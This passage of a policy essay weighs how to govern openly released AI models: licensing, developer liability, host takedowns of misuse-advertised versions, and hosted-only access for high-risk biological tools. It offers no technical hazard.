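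Low-capability models need little more than a short test by the developer. A licensing office would have to review an enormous number of releases and would rarely prevent misuse, because each model has many substitutes. Making the original developer liable for every misuse would frighten universities and small companies more than it would deter criminals. Hosts can help more by removing modified versions advertised for fraud or attacks. Determined users would find those versions elsewhere, but many opportunists would not bother.

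Most narrow models need no restriction. Developers of the few high-risk biological tools should withhold the most hazardous data and offer the tools through a hosted interface, with full downloads only for people who have a specific need. A licence would be reasonable for models trained on restricted laboratory results, since there would be few of them and the data's custodians could refuse to supply unlicensed developers. Nationality is a poor test for access, because many scientists who need these tools work in international teams.

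Prohibition makes sense only for an individual unpublished model that has failed its tests and whose developer cannot make it safer, not for any of the three classes as a whole. For high-risk biological tools that are already open, hosts can make copies harder to find, but DNA manufacturers have a better chance of stopping someone from using the results.
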